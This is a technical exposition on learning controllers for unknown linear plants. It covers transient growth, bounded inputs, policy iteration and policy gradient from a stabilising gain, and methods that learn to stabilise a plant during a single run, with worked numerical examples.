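The temporary growth that can make a stabilising policy unsafe can also occur with zero input. Consider a plant with two variables whose matrix A has rows (0.9, 10) and (0, 0.9). Both eigenvalues are 0.9, as in the one-variable example, but at each step the second variable adds ten times its value to the first. From a start at (0, 1), the first variable after t steps is

10t × 0.9ᵗ⁻¹

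From (0, 1) with zero input, the first variable rises from 0 to 10 after one step and 18 after two. It peaks at 38.7 at steps 9 and 10, and falls below 1 only at step 63. If exploration has brought the plant to (0, 1), the fallback of switching the input off therefore does not prevent this growth. A steady input of 1 acting on the second variable drives the first even higher, towards 1,000.

To estimate how large such growth can be, mathematicians use the Kreiss constant:

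𝒦(A) = sup (|z| − 1)·‖(zI − A)⁻¹‖, over all complex z with |z| > 1

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Inertia-Sensitive Kreiss Bounds for J-Selfadjoint Matrices*, review how it limits the largest amplification, ℳ(A), which is the maximum of ‖Aᵗ‖ over all t. For a plant with n variables,

𝒦(A) ≤ ℳ(A) ≤ e·n·𝒦(A)

where e is about 2.718. In the example 𝒦 is about 25, which places the largest amplification between 25 and 136. The true value is 38.7. For general matrices the factor n is essentially unavoidable, so the range can be wide for a large plant. According to *Computing the Kreiss Constant of a Matrix* (2019), the constant is 1 for a stable normal matrix and can be arbitrarily large for others. Computing it also requires A, which the learner does not yet have.

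Apkarian and Noll (2019), in *Optimizing the Kreiss constant*, note that large transients can trigger nonlinear effects that cause instability or sustained oscillation, even if the eigenvalues look well damped. They propose choosing the feedback to make the Kreiss constant of the closed loop small.

A small nonlinear term also breaks the bound on the effect of inputs. Take the plant

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.1x(t)³ + u(t)

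Near zero, the plant with the cubic term behaves like the 0.9 plant. Without control, it returns to zero from any state between −1 and 1 and diverges from any state outside that range. A constant input of 0.05 pushes the state past 1 and then to infinity, because the cubic term weakens the decay. The linear model predicts that the same input will raise the state to at most 0.5. The largest constant input for which the state settles is about 0.038.

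### The point of no return

Limited actuators create a sharper difference between stable and unstable plants, because only an unstable plant has a point of no return, where the strongest input just cancels the growth. If the plant multiplies the state by a > 1 at each step and inputs are limited to between −U and U, this point is at a state of U/(a − 1). For the 1.2 plant with inputs between −1 and 1, it is 5. Full correction brings the state from 4.9 to zero in 22 steps, but from 5.1 the state grows past 10 in the same number of steps despite the same correction.

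Disturbances bring this point closer. If they can push the state by up to 0.5 at each step, cancelling them may take half of the available input, and recovery is guaranteed only from states below 2.5. A backup policy has to take over before the state reaches that limit. If the disturbances are Gaussian, and so unbounded, the state will eventually cross the point of no return under any policy, although this may take a very long time.

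The 0.9 plant has no such point. From a state of 1,000, it returns to below 1 in 66 steps without control, and full correction brings it to zero in 44. A learner on this plant can make a large mistake and still recover, if the large state has not damaged anything in the meantime.

For plants with many variables, Stein tracks the state along an unstable eigenvector. The plant's push in that direction is proportional to the state, while the controller's push has a fixed maximum. Once the state is far enough out, the plant's push is always larger and the controller cannot bring the state back. The argument also covers limits on how fast an actuator can move.

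For a linear plant without noise, bounded feedback can bring the state back from any starting point if and only if the spectral radius of A is at most 1 and unbounded feedback could stabilise the plant. Ramponi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2009) credit earlier work with the proof in *Attaining mean square boundedness of a marginally stable stochastic linear system*.

### Marginally stable plants

A plant with a spectral radius of exactly 1 is on the boundary between stable and unstable. The level of water in a tank is a simple example. With equal flows in and out, the level stays where it is, and any surplus accumulates:

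x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)

Zero input does not stabilise the plant here, but any growth is much slower than on an unstable plant. The table compares the three one-variable plants. The noise has variance 1, and the last two rows assume inputs between −1 and 1.

| | 0.9 plant | 1.0 plant | 1.2 plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilising gains | −1.9 to 0.1 | −2 to 0 | −2.2 to −0.2 |
| Standard deviation after 50 steps of noise, zero input | 2.3 | 7.1 | 13,700 |
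| Most that 50 inputs can add to the state | 9.9 | 50 | 45,500 |
| States from which recovery is possible, without noise | all | all | between −5 and 5 |

Ramponi and colleagues show that bounded inputs can also keep a noisy plant of this kind under control. With one variable, their policy subtracts the whole state if its magnitude is below a limit r, and otherwise moves the state towards zero by r. They prove that the state's variance stays bounded if r exceeds the average size of the disturbances. For Gaussian noise with variance 1, that average is about 0.8, so an input limit of 1 is enough. They extend the result to plants with several variables, using policies that may depend on a few past states.

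Their policy requires a model of the plant. A learner that had the input's sign wrong would push the state away from zero, but with bounded inputs the state would move by only about 1 per step. The queues in the experiments of Pavse and colleagues also grew slowly, and the learner had time to correct a bad first policy. Slow growth does not by itself make a plant easy to learn, though.

Growth is faster if an eigenvalue of 1 is repeated in a way that links two variables, such as the position and velocity of an object that moves without friction. The velocity accumulates random pushes, and the position accumulates the velocity. With velocity noise of variance 1 per step, the standard deviation of the position after 50 steps is about 200, compared with 7 for the water tank. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen note that such linked eigenvalues make the amplification unbounded even without noise, although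 no eigenvalue lies outside the unit circle. The noise-free theorem on bounded feedback still applies to these plants, but Ramponi and colleagues exclude them from their result on noise.

### Plants with stable and unstable parts

Each eigenvector of A, with its eigenvalue, describes one mode of the plant, a pattern of motion that grows or decays at its own rate. In many plants, most modes decay and a few grow. *On the Sample Complexity of Stabilizing LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory* (Hu, Wierman and Qu, 2022) defines the instability index k as the number of eigenvalues with absolute value above 1. If k = 0 and no eigenvalue has absolute value exactly 1, the plant is stable with zero input, so nothing has to be learned to stabilise it. If k is 1 or more, zero input does not stabilise the plant, even if every other mode decays.

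*Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* notes that large unstable plants often have only a few unstable modes. This matters because the state grows while the learner collects data. Identifying all of A takes about n samples for a plant with n variables. In 100 steps, a mode that grows by 20% per step becomes about 80 million times larger. Hu and colleagues avoid much of this growth by learning only the unstable modes.

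Consider a plant with one mode of each kind and a shared input:

z₁(t+1) = 1.2z₁(t) + u(t)

z₂(t+1) = 0.9z₂(t) + u(t)

With inputs limited to 1, the plant can recover from z₂ = 1,000 as long as z₁ is between −5 and 5. If z₁ is 5.1, it cannot recover, whatever the value of z₂.

The feedback u = −0.5z₁ stabilises the first mode and gives closed-loop eigenvalues of 0.7 and 0.9. The input disturbs the second mode, but that mode still decays. In general, feedback that depends only on the unstable coordinates does not change the stable eigenvalues of A.

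A learner has to estimate these coordinates from data, and an error can destabilize the closed loop. Suppose it estimates z₁ as z₁ + cz₂, so the input is −0.5(z₁ + cz₂). The closed loop becomes unstable once c reaches 0.3. At c = 0.4, its eigenvalues are about 1.02 and 0.38. The learner can therefore leave the stable mode out of its model, but its feedback must not respond too strongly to that mode.

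### Collecting data on a stable plant

In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), Lazic, Lu and colleagues let a learner control the fan speeds and water valves of several dozen cooling units on a real server floor at Google. For three hours, it explored by varying each input in a separate random walk, with changes every 30 seconds, within a range that past operation had shown to be safe. They also limited the size of each change to protect the hardware. Where there are no past data, they suggest starting with a narrow range and widening it gradually.

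The cooling study does not analyse the plant's stability, but its method relies on temperatures and pressures staying acceptable while the inputs follow a random walk that does not depend on them. This is plausible for cooling because hotter air gives up more heat to the chilled water, which limits the rise in temperature. The X-29 aircraft is unstable without control, so the same random walk would crash it.

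Lazic and colleagues then compared three controllers, each trained on different data, by running each for about a day. Under comparable conditions, the controller trained on the random walks had the lowest power and water cost. One trained on a week of data from the existing controllers cost 7% more, despite having 56 times as much data. The existing controllers had kept conditions so steady that the data revealed little about the effect of other inputs. A third controller, trained on three hours of data from a learner that always applied the inputs it currently estimated to be best, cost 27% more.

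Some methods state the stability requirement explicitly. Lee and Kim (2021), in *Data-Driven Control Design with LMIs and Dynamic Programming*, describe a way to collect data in a single run that needs a stabilising gain K or, failing that, a stable A. It alternates between two phases:

- In the settling phase, the controller applies u = Kx, or zero input if A is stable, until the state is close to zero.
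- In the exploration phase, it adds Gaussian noise to the input for n steps, where n is the number of state variables, and records the results.

The settling phase replaces a reset. Lee and Kim prove that, for a plant without disturbances whose inputs can steer every variable, repeating the cycle eventually produces data that determine A and B. Settling can be slow without control. On the 0.9 plant, the state takes 44 steps to fall from 10 to 0.1 with zero input, and 6 steps with K = −0.5. The 1.2 plant would never settle with zero input.

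Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, assume that zero input keeps the plant stable and also satisfies the safety constraints with a margin. Each constraint must hold with at least a chosen probability at every step. Their algorithm selects a policy using an optimistic reading of the data, then shifts it towards the zero policy until it satisfies the constraints even on a pessimistic reading.

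Suppose the state of the 0.9 plant, with Gaussian noise of variance 1, has to stay below 6 with 99% probability. With zero input, it stays below 5.3 with that probability. That margin leaves room for a dither with a standard deviation of about 0.5. If the limit were 5, zero input would break it about 1.5% of the time, and the learner would have no safe policy to fall back on even though the plant would be just as stable.

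For a plant that does not meet the assumption, Hutchinson and colleagues allow a known gain K to replace the zero policy if K stabilises the plant and satisfies the constraints with a margin. The input becomes u = Kx + ū, and the learner chooses only ū. With ū as the input, the plant's matrix is A + BK, which is stable.

Methods that use neural networks can have a similar requirement. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a learner that needs a plant model that is accurate at least near the starting point before it can explore safely. For a cart-pole, which is unstable, the initial data came from a conventional LQR controller that already kept the pole upright.

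## The case for starting from a policy already known to stabilise

On a plant that is unstable without control, a known stabilising gain can replace the zero policy as the starting point. Supporters argue that such a gain is usually available. A plant in service already has a controller that keeps it running. For a new plant, Sforni and colleagues note that engineers typically have an approximate model, from which they can compute a first gain. The learner then only has to improve a policy that works. For linear plants, there are proofs that it can do so without applying an unstable gain.

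### Policy iteration

The oldest method of this kind is policy iteration. David Kleinman published a version for continuous-time linear plants in 1968, and G. A. Hewer followed with one for discrete time in 1971. Each round has two steps. Policy evaluation solves the Lyapunov equation for the current gain K, which gives the matrix P and the cost xᵀPx of starting at x. Policy improvement then looks for the best input at the present step, assuming that the controller goes back to K afterwards. The answer is a new gain:

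K_new = −(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

If K is stabilising, so is K_new. The new input is at least as good as the old one, so under K_new, xᵀPx falls at every step by at least the cost of that step. This makes the old cost a Lyapunov function for the new closed loop. *Robustness of Online Identification-based Policy Iteration to Noisy Data* (2025) states the full theorem: if the first gain is stabilising, so is every later one, the cost from any starting state never rises between iterations, and the gains converge to the optimal one.

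The proof fails if the first gain is not stabilising, because P is then not a cost. The table shows the formula's results for the 1.2 plant, which is stabilised by gains between −2.2 and −0.2, again with a cost of x² + u² per step.

| Round | From −0.5 | From −0.201 | From +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.852 | −1.198 | +8.2 |
| 2 | −0.795 | −0.851 | +4.3 |
| 3 | −0.794 | −0.795 | +2.4 |
| Limit | −0.794 | −0.794 | +1.26 |

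Even from −0.201, at the edge of the range, the method gets close to the best gain in three rounds. From +0.3 it also converges, but to a gain that multiplies the state by 2.46 at every step. Starting at 0 happens to give −2.14, just inside the range. *Data-Driven Policy Iteration Without an Initial Stabilizing Policy* (2026) describes Kleinman's method as "not self-starting" for this reason.

Kleinman and Hewer assumed that A and B are known, but later methods use measurements instead. *Data-Driven Continuous-Time LQR* (2026) uses one batch of off-policy data to evaluate many gains, so the plant can stay on its old controller while a computer works through the rounds. *Data-Driven Critic-Free Policy Iteration for Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2026) proves that, with suitable data and a stabilising first gain, its equations have exactly one solution in each round, Kleinman's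 gain. *Data-Enabled Policy and Value Iteration for Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Output Feedback Control* (2026) extends the approach to plants whose sensors do not measure the whole state.

### Why gradient descent stays inside the stabilising set

Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved that policy-gradient methods also reach the best gain from a stabilising start. With u = Kx, the gradient of the cost is

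∇J(K) = 2[(R + BᵀPB)K + BᵀPA]Σ

P is again the solution of the Lyapunov equation for K, and Σ is the sum of xxᵀ over all time steps, averaged over the starting states. For K = −0.5 on the 1.2 plant, P is 2.45 and Σ is 1.96, which gives the gradient of 4.8 found earlier.

It is not obvious that following this gradient leads to the best gain, because the problem is not convex. With three or more state variables, the average of two stabilising gains can be unstable. Fazel and colleagues show that the cost nevertheless satisfies a condition called gradient domination:

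J(K) − J(K*) ≤ λ‖∇J(K)‖²

where K* is the best gain and λ is a constant that depends on the problem. The gradient can therefore be zero only at the best gain, and descent cannot get stuck anywhere else.

The cost must also keep the gains away from the edge of the stabilising set. In *LQR through the Lens of First Order Methods*, Bu, Mesbahi and colleagues (2019) prove that the cost rises without limit as the gains approach that edge. Their lower bound is a constant times 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the spectral radius of the closed loop. On the 1.2 plant with a starting state of 1, the constant is 1, so the cost is at least 50 at ρ = 0.99 and 500 at ρ = 0.999. They sum the costs from starting states that together span the state space, because a run from a single state can miss an instability. For example, if a closed loop multiplies the first variable by 1.2 and the second by 0.5 at each step,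 a run from (0, 1) has a finite cost although the loop is unstable.

A gradient step lowers the cost at first. The cost is infinite at the edge of the set of stabilising gains, so before the step can reach that edge, it must pass a gain where the cost has returned to its starting value. A step that stops before that gain gives a stabilising policy with a lower cost, and the same argument applies to the next step.

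On the 1.2 plant, the cost is 2.45 at K = −0.5. As K decreases, the cost falls to its minimum at −0.79, then rises back to 2.45 at −1.20, well short of the stability limit at −2.2. A gradient step from K = −0.5 therefore lowers the cost if the step size is below 0.148, and makes the closed loop unstable only if it is above 0.357. K = −0.201 is also stabilising, but the gradient there is about 520,000, so the step size has to be below 0.0000038 to lower the cost. That limit is about 39,000 times smaller than the one at K = −0.5.

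The safe step sizes that Fazel and colleagues derive depend on the sizes of A and B, so a learner that does not know the plant cannot calculate them, and a designer needs some idea of the plant to choose one. The safe step sizes also shrink as the cost of the first gain rises, so a mediocre first gain makes learning slower. Policy iteration has no step size to choose. Fazel and colleagues show that it is a Gauss–Newton method, which rescales the gradient using P and Σ and then takes a full step.

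They also cover the case where A and B are unknown and the learner has only a simulator. The learner adds small random changes to the gain, runs each altered gain for a limited time, and estimates the gradient from the differences in cost. The number and length of the runs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem and the cost of the first gain. The random changes must be small enough that the altered gains are stabilising too, and at K = −0.201 a change of 0.002 can be too large.

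The number of runs can still be impractical on a real machine. In *Policy iteration using Q-functions*, Coppens and Patrinos (2022) used 3,000 runs of 100 steps for each gradient estimate on a simulated plant with only two state variables.

### Relearn LQR

Relearn LQR, the single-run method of Sforni and colleagues described earlier, avoids these separate runs. In full, the controller does the following at every time step:

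1. It applies u(t) = K(t)x(t) + d(t). The dither d(t) is a mixture of sine waves. For a plant with n state variables, n + 1 frequencies are enough, each twice the one before.
2. It records the next state and stacks x(t) and u(t) into one vector, z(t).
3. It updates two running sums, H ← λH + z(t)z(t)ᵀ and S ← λS + z(t)x(t+1)ᵀ. The factor λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast old samples lose weight.
4. It moves its estimate θ of A and B a fraction γ of the way towards the least-squares fit: θ ← θ − γH†(Hθ − S), where H† is the pseudoinverse of H.
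5. It takes one gradient step, K ← K − γG(K, θ). G is half the gradient given above, with the estimates in place of A and B and with starting states that cover all directions equally.

The proof separates two timescales. The state and the running sums change quickly, while the model and the gain move by an amount proportional to γ. If γ is small, the plant has time to settle into a steady oscillation, driven by the dither, before the gain changes much. Sforni and colleagues therefore first analyse an averaged system in which the plant has always settled. In that system, the model error shrinks by a fraction γ at every step, and the gain follows the gradient of an increasingly accurate model. They prove that the averaged system converges, then use an averaging theorem to extend the result to the real system.

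If γ is small enough, the model converges exponentially fast to the true A and B, and the gain converges exponentially fast to the best gain. Every gain along the way is stabilising. The state ends up oscillating around zero, and the designer can make the oscillation as small as desired by reducing the dither. The proof assumes that the plant has no disturbances and does not change. It shows that a suitable γ exists but does not give a way to calculate one in advance.

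Sforni and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft with four state variables (forward speed, angle of attack, pitch rate and pitch angle) and two inputs, the elevator and the flaperons. The matrices they give imply an unstable mode that grows at about 5.5 per second, nearly as fast as the X-29's. At 20 steps a second, the mode grows by a factor of about 1.27 per step. The gain and the model both converged, and after an initial transient the state oscillated around zero.

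In this test γ was 0.0005, so the model error halved only about every 70 seconds once the plant had settled. Without control, the unstable mode would grow a thousandfold in a second and a half. The aircraft therefore depended almost entirely on its initial gain for the first few minutes.

In a second test, the aircraft's matrices drifted to new values, with most of the change over about 18 minutes. The errors in cost and model rose during the drift and then fell again. The learner did not have to restart.

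The first gain must be close to the best one and the first model close to the true plant, which is a stricter condition than starting from a stabilising gain. The model matters because the learner uses it to compute the gradient. On the 1.2 plant, K = −0.5 is stabilising, but a learner that estimates A as 1.6 would predict a closed-loop factor of 1.1. The predicted cost is then infinite, and the gradient formula no longer gives its gradient. Under the stricter condition, the proof establishes exact convergence and covers the plant, the model and the gain together. According to Sforni and colleagues, the proofs for earlier methods that need only a stabilising gain show convergence to a neighbourhood of the best gain and do not analyse the combined system.

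*Direct Data-Driven Linear Quadratic Tracking via Policy Optimization* (Kang and You, 2026) comes closer to the weaker condition. Its controller also learns in a single run, updates its policy at every step and tracks a moving target. It needs a stabilising first policy and an initial batch of informative data, and the proof allows disturbances. The extra cost compared with the best policy shrinks geometrically to a remainder that depends on the ratio of useful excitation to noise. This ratio must stay above a threshold that depends on A and B. The simulated plant was stable without control, so Kang and You could start from the zero policy, but their experiments do not show how the method performs on an unstable plant.

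### Too few data can spoil a good first gain

Policy iteration preserves stability only if the evaluation is accurate. Suppose a learner on the 1.2 plant starts from K = −0.5 and has the right value of A, but estimates B as 0.45 instead of 1. The closed-loop factor in its model is 0.975, so the current gain appears to barely stabilise the plant and to perform very poorly. One round of policy iteration then gives a gain of −2.23. This gain is excellent in the model, but it makes the real plant's closed-loop factor −1.03, which is unstable.

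Coppens and Patrinos observed such failures in simulation. Their plant, based on the pitch control of a satellite, has random disturbances that scale with the state and the input. The learner estimates a Q-function rather than a model of the plant. The Q-function gives the cost of applying a given input now and following the current policy afterwards. For this plant, it is a quadratic with six unknown coefficients, from which the learner can calculate an improved gain directly.

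One experiment tested learning from few data. The learner received five runs of ten steps in each of 100 rounds, and the experiment was repeated 1,000 times. The first gain was stabilising, but in some repetitions the learner produced unstable gains in the first few rounds, and most of these policies stayed unstable afterwards. Smaller values of the parameter β₀, which give more weight to the learner's initial guess of the Q-function, led to fewer unstable gains. At β₀ = 0.1, there were none in any of the 1,000 repetitions.

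These unstable gains never acted on the simulated plant, because the fixed first gain collected all the data. If the learner had applied each new gain in a single run, the unstable ones would have made the state start to grow. Coppens and Patrinos did try such a run, with 100 steps per round and β₀ = 100, and it converged. It came closer to the best policy than learning from the fixed gain had, possibly because the data were more informative.

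Coppens and Patrinos suggest addressing the problem by collecting more data in the first rounds. Lowering β₀ can also help, but only if the initial guess is good. The guess was good in their experiments because the best gain for the initial Q-function was the stabilising first gain itself. They also found that a learner that first fits a model and then designs a controller from it had no stability problems and needed no tuning.

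A third answer is to take smaller steps. *KL-Regularized Policy Iteration for Adaptive LQR* (2026) includes a proof that a gain update scaled down by a large enough matrix keeps the closed loop stable and lowers the cost matrix P. A single bad estimate then does less damage, and the learner can correct it with the next data.

### Switching between stable loops can diverge

An extreme example shows why a learner cannot switch freely between stabilising gains. Suppose one gain gives a closed-loop matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), and another gives one with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). Both matrices have only zero eigenvalues, and either loop on its own brings any state to exactly zero within two steps. But if the controller alternates between them from a start at (0, 1), the state goes to (2, 0), (0, 4), (8, 0) and so on. Its magnitude doubles at every step and is about a million times larger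 after 20 steps.

The Lyapunov functions of the two loops explain the growth. If the cost is the sum of the squared state variables, the function is x₁² + 5x₂² for the first loop and 5x₁² + x₂² for the second. The first step lowers the first function from 5 to 4 and ends at the state (2, 0). The second function is 20 there, and the next step lowers it to 16. Each step reduces the active loop's function by a fifth, but each switch moves to a function whose value at that state is five times larger.

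This also explains why Relearn LQR and the method of Kang and You need small steps. If the change of gain at each step raised the function by less than a quarter, the reduction of a fifth would more than cancel the increase, and the state would still decay.

Kang and You use this idea to bound the state. The effect of the initial state decays exponentially, and the rest is at most a constant times the largest combined push from the dither, the target and the disturbances. The bound can be very loose. If the highest cost of any policy used is 100 times the smallest weight in Q and R, the bound allows the initial state to grow tenfold and multiplies the largest push by about 4,000. The theorem rules out exponential growth, but a plant with tight safety limits needs a separate guarantee.

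A change of gain can also disturb a plant that is already at rest. In *Data-driven Linear Quadratic Integral Control*, Gießler, Jané-Soneira and Hohmann (2026) study controllers with integral action, which add up past errors and use the sum to supply a steady input. Suppose a heater must deliver 10 units to keep a room at the right temperature, and its controller has an integral gain of 2 and a stored sum of 5. If the learner doubles the gain, the heater suddenly delivers 20 units, and the room overheats until the sum has fallen. Gießler and colleagues compare this controller with one that avoids the jump by calculating only the change in the input. They demonstrate learning during operation on a simulated power converter in a small direct-current grid.

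### Someone has to supply the first gain

None of these replies includes a method for finding the initial gain. Coppens and Patrinos supplied theirs, and Kang and You chose a plant for which a gain of zero works. Fazel and colleagues suspect that the need for a stabilising initial gain may be inherent in methods that improve a policy by small changes, because these methods must start from a finite cost.

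Supporters can point to existing industrial controllers, which are often suitable even if nobody wrote them in the form u = Kx. A PID controller, for example, reacts to the current error, its sum over time and its rate of change. Gießler and colleagues show how to rewrite one as a gain acting on an enlarged state that includes the sum. The conversion requires knowing only how the sensors relate to the state, unless the controller uses the rate-of-change term, in which case it also requires A and B.

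A working controller is good evidence of stability only for the plant as it runs now. If the load changes or a part wears, the gain may no longer stabilise the plant, and then none of the proofs apply. Sforni and colleagues' drift test covers a slow change that begins after the learner has converged, not a sudden one at the start.

For a plant with neither a controller nor a usable model, other methods learn the first gain on the running plant or find it in simulation. The proofs above also apply only to linear plants. A known policy stabilises a nonlinear plant only within the policy's region of attraction, where it can serve as a backup while the learner explores.

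## The case for learning to stabilise on the running plant

Critics object that starting from a known policy assumes away the hardest part of the problem. Hu and colleagues call the assumption impractical, because finding a stabilising gain is nontrivial and matters as much as any guarantee about cost. Chen and Hazan (2020), in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, require the learner to approach the performance of the best policy in an unknown environment in one uninterrupted run, without a simulator, resets or an initial stabilising gain.

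The state usually grows at first, since the learner does not yet know which inputs would limit the growth. The methods differ mainly in how they keep this phase short.

### Regret and optimism

Researchers usually judge such a learner by its regret. This is the learner's total cost over T steps, minus the total cost of the best policy in some reference class, chosen with hindsight:

Regret(T) = J_T(learner) − min J_T(π), over all policies π in the class

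If regret grows more slowly than T, the average extra cost per step tends to zero. A regret of √T, for example, averages 0.01 per step after 10,000 steps and 0.001 per step after a million. However, regret is a poor measure of safety because it only adds up costs. With a cost of x², one step at x = 1,000 counts the same as a million steps at x = 1.

Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and Csaba Szepesvári started this line of work in 2011 with an algorithm that needs no stabilising gain and follows the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty. The learner keeps a set of the models (pairs of A and B) that are plausible given the data, picks the one whose best policy would have the lowest cost, and applies that policy. The cost is low if the model is right; otherwise, the new data help to exclude it.

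Early on, an optimistic choice of model can produce a controller that fails to stabilise the plant. Suppose the real plant is x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), and the data still allow any A between 0.4 and 1.6 and any B between 0.2 and 1.8. With a cost of x² + u² per step, the model with the lowest optimal cost is A = 0.4 and B = 1.8, which is stable without control and responds strongly to the input. The best gain for that model is about −0.17, but the real plant needs a gain below −0.2, so the state keeps growing.

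The 2011 algorithm's regret bound is proportional to √T, but it also includes a factor of about (n + d)ⁿ⁺ᵈ for a plant with n state variables and d inputs. With four state variables and two inputs, that factor is about 46,656. Chen and Hazan add that the algorithm's running time may be exponential in the worst case.

### Identify, then stabilise

Chen and Hazan's algorithm runs in polynomial time. It first uses large test inputs to estimate A and B, then computes a stabilising gain from the estimates, and finally switches to a low-regret method that needs such a gain.

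The test inputs must affect the state much more than anything else does. Suppose the 1.2 plant starts at x = 1 and disturbances can be as large as 1. After an input of 100, the next state is between 100.2 and 102.2, so dividing it by 100 gives B to within about 2%. If the learner then applies no input, the ratio of the next two states gives A to within 0.01. With a test input of 1, the estimate of B could be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.2, and the estimate of A could be wrong by 0.8. The larger input gives better estimates but drives the state to about 120 after two steps, and nearly all of that comes from the input rather than the instability.

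A plant with several inputs needs a separate pulse for each. If the inputs can steer every state variable within p steps, the learner applies a pulse to one input, waits p steps, and moves on to the next. Each pulse has to outweigh the effects of the earlier ones, which are still growing, so the algorithm multiplies the pulse size by λᵖ⁺¹/ε₀ each time, where λ is at least 8 and ε₀ is a small accuracy parameter. With p = 1, λ = 8 and ε₀ = 0.01, the first pulse is 100 and the tenth is about 2 × 10³⁶. Lale, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Fast Stabilization in Linear Dynamical Systems*, left the algorithm out of their experiments because it would have used inputs of about 10²⁸ on one of their test plants.

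To compute a gain, the learner solves a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem over matrices that computers can solve efficiently. The unknown is the covariance matrix Σ of the state and input when random noise of variance 1 constantly disturbs the plant. Σ has to reproduce itself from one step to the next:

Σₓₓ = (A B) Σ (A B)ᵀ + I

The gain is then K = Σᵤₓ Σₓₓ⁻¹. On the 1.2 plant with u = Kx, the condition is s = (1.2 + K)²s + 1, where s is the variance of the state. This equation has a positive solution for s only if K is stabilising, so any solution of the program gives a gain that stabilises the model. The program also limits the total variance of the states and inputs. In the example, a limit of 10 leaves only gains between about −1.93 and −0.25, a little inside the full stabilising range of −2.2 to −0.2. This margin allows the gain to work on the real plant even though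 the estimates are slightly wrong.

The learner applies this gain until the state is small again. A closed-loop factor of 0.7 would bring a state of 120 below 1 in 14 steps if there were no further disturbances. In the last phase, the learner uses its model to work out the recent disturbances and adds a weighted sum of them to Kx. The total cost is convex in the weights, though not in K, so standard methods can improve the weights step by step. The regret in this phase grows as T^(2/3) for general convex costs and as √T for strongly convex ones, such as the LQR cost. These bounds hold even if an adversary chooses the disturbances and the costs.

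The regret from the first two phases is exponential in the size of the plant, but it is a constant that is added only once, whereas in the 2011 bound the exponential factor multiplies √T. With a factor of 1,000 and 10,000 steps, for instance, the regret would be about 1,100 if the two terms add and 100,000 if they multiply. Chen and Hazan also prove that on some plants any learner incurs exponential regret at the start, but they leave open whether the inputs themselves have to be exponentially large.

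The algorithm does need some prior knowledge as input: the number p, a bound on the size of A and B, and a bound on how hard the plant is to steer.

### More exploration at the start

Lale and colleagues keep the optimistic method but make it explore more. An optimistic learner mainly visits states where it expects low costs, so it may never learn about directions that matter for stability. Their algorithm, StabL, adds random noise to the optimistic input for a fixed number of steps at the start. The noise excites every direction, and after this period the optimistic gains stabilise the plant with high probability.

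Switching between stabilising gains can make the state grow, so StabL keeps each gain for a minimum number of steps and changes it only after the data have become substantially more informative. It applies to any plant that some gain can stabilise, whereas Chen and Hazan's algorithm requires inputs that can steer every state variable.

In simulation, Lale and colleagues compared StabL with the 2011 algorithm and two simpler learners. The simpler learners treat the current estimates of A and B as exact, apply the best gain for those estimates, and add noise that either stays constant or fades. The table gives the largest size (norm) the state reached in 200 steps, averaged over 200 runs.

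| Method | Slightly unstable test plant | Boeing 747 |
|---|---|---|
| StabL | 13 | 34 |
| Optimism alone (2011) | 9,600 | 1,600 |
| Current estimates, constant noise | 3,300 | 50 |
| Current estimates, fading noise | 20 | 46 |

A minority of runs cause most of the regret. On the slightly unstable plant, the 2011 algorithm's average regret was about four million times StabL's, but in the best half of the runs it was only about five times as large. StabL's advantage over the learner with fading noise is much smaller. On the Boeing 747, regret in the worst 5% of runs reached about 75 with StabL and 80 with fading noise.

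The theory still allows a large transient. While StabL explores and then brings the state back down, the bound on the state is of order (n + d)ⁿ⁺ᵈ, the same expression as in the 2011 regret bound. But this factor no longer multiplies the regret of the whole run.

In Thompson sampling, the learner draws a model at random from its current beliefs about the plant, rather than choosing an optimistic one, and acts as if that model were true. Some of the resulting control laws may be unstable, so *Thompson Sampling-Based Learning and Control for Unknown Dynamic Systems* recommends a backup policy. This is sensible, but it weakens the case for an autonomous learner, because somebody has to supply a backup policy that works.

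### Stopping as soon as one gain is enough

A learner can stop exploring long before it knows A and B precisely, because it needs only a gain that stabilises every model still consistent with the data. In the earlier example, with A between 0.4 and 1.6 and B between 0.2 and 1.8, no such gain exists. Stabilising the model with A = 1.6 and B = 0.2 requires a gain below −3, while stabilising the one with A = 0.4 and B = 1.8 requires a gain above about −0.78. Once the data have narrowed A to between 1.1 and 1.3 and B to between 0.8 and 1.2, any gain between −1.75 and −0.375 stabilises all the remaining models.

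*Learning Stabilizing Controllers for Unstable Linear Quadratic Regulators from a Single Trajectory* gives a rule for when to stop exploring. After every step, the learner computes an ellipsoid that contains the true system matrices A and B with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It then solves a semidefinite program, which either yields a gain that stabilises every system in the ellipsoid or has no solution yet. The paper proves that, with random test inputs, the search ends in finite time with high probability. The search takes longer on plants where even the best gain leaves little margin for error.

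Random inputs do not restrain the state during the search, so the paper also tests noisy feedback, using provisional gains computed from the data so far. The proof that the search ends no longer applies with feedback, but if the search does end, the stopping rule is still valid. The table shows medians for a simulated plant with three state variables. The cost includes bringing the state back to zero after the search.

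| Input while exploring | Steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 44 | 6,000 |
| Best gain for the current estimates, plus noise | 25 | 490 |
| Gain with the smallest worst-case growth, plus noise | 24 | 1,200 |
| Gain that tolerates the largest errors in the estimates, plus noise | 26 | 1,300 |

The shape of the uncertainty set also affects the search. With random inputs and a ball instead of an ellipsoid, the search took 84 steps and had a control cost of about 60,000, because a ball has to be as wide in every direction as the ellipsoid is in its widest.

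The fastest mode of this plant grows by only 2.4% per step, so 44 steps without control multiply it by less than 3. At 20% per step, the same 44 steps would multiply it by about 3,000. But fast growth makes a plant easier to identify. On a one-variable plant with A = 1.5 and B = 1.8, the search ended after four steps.

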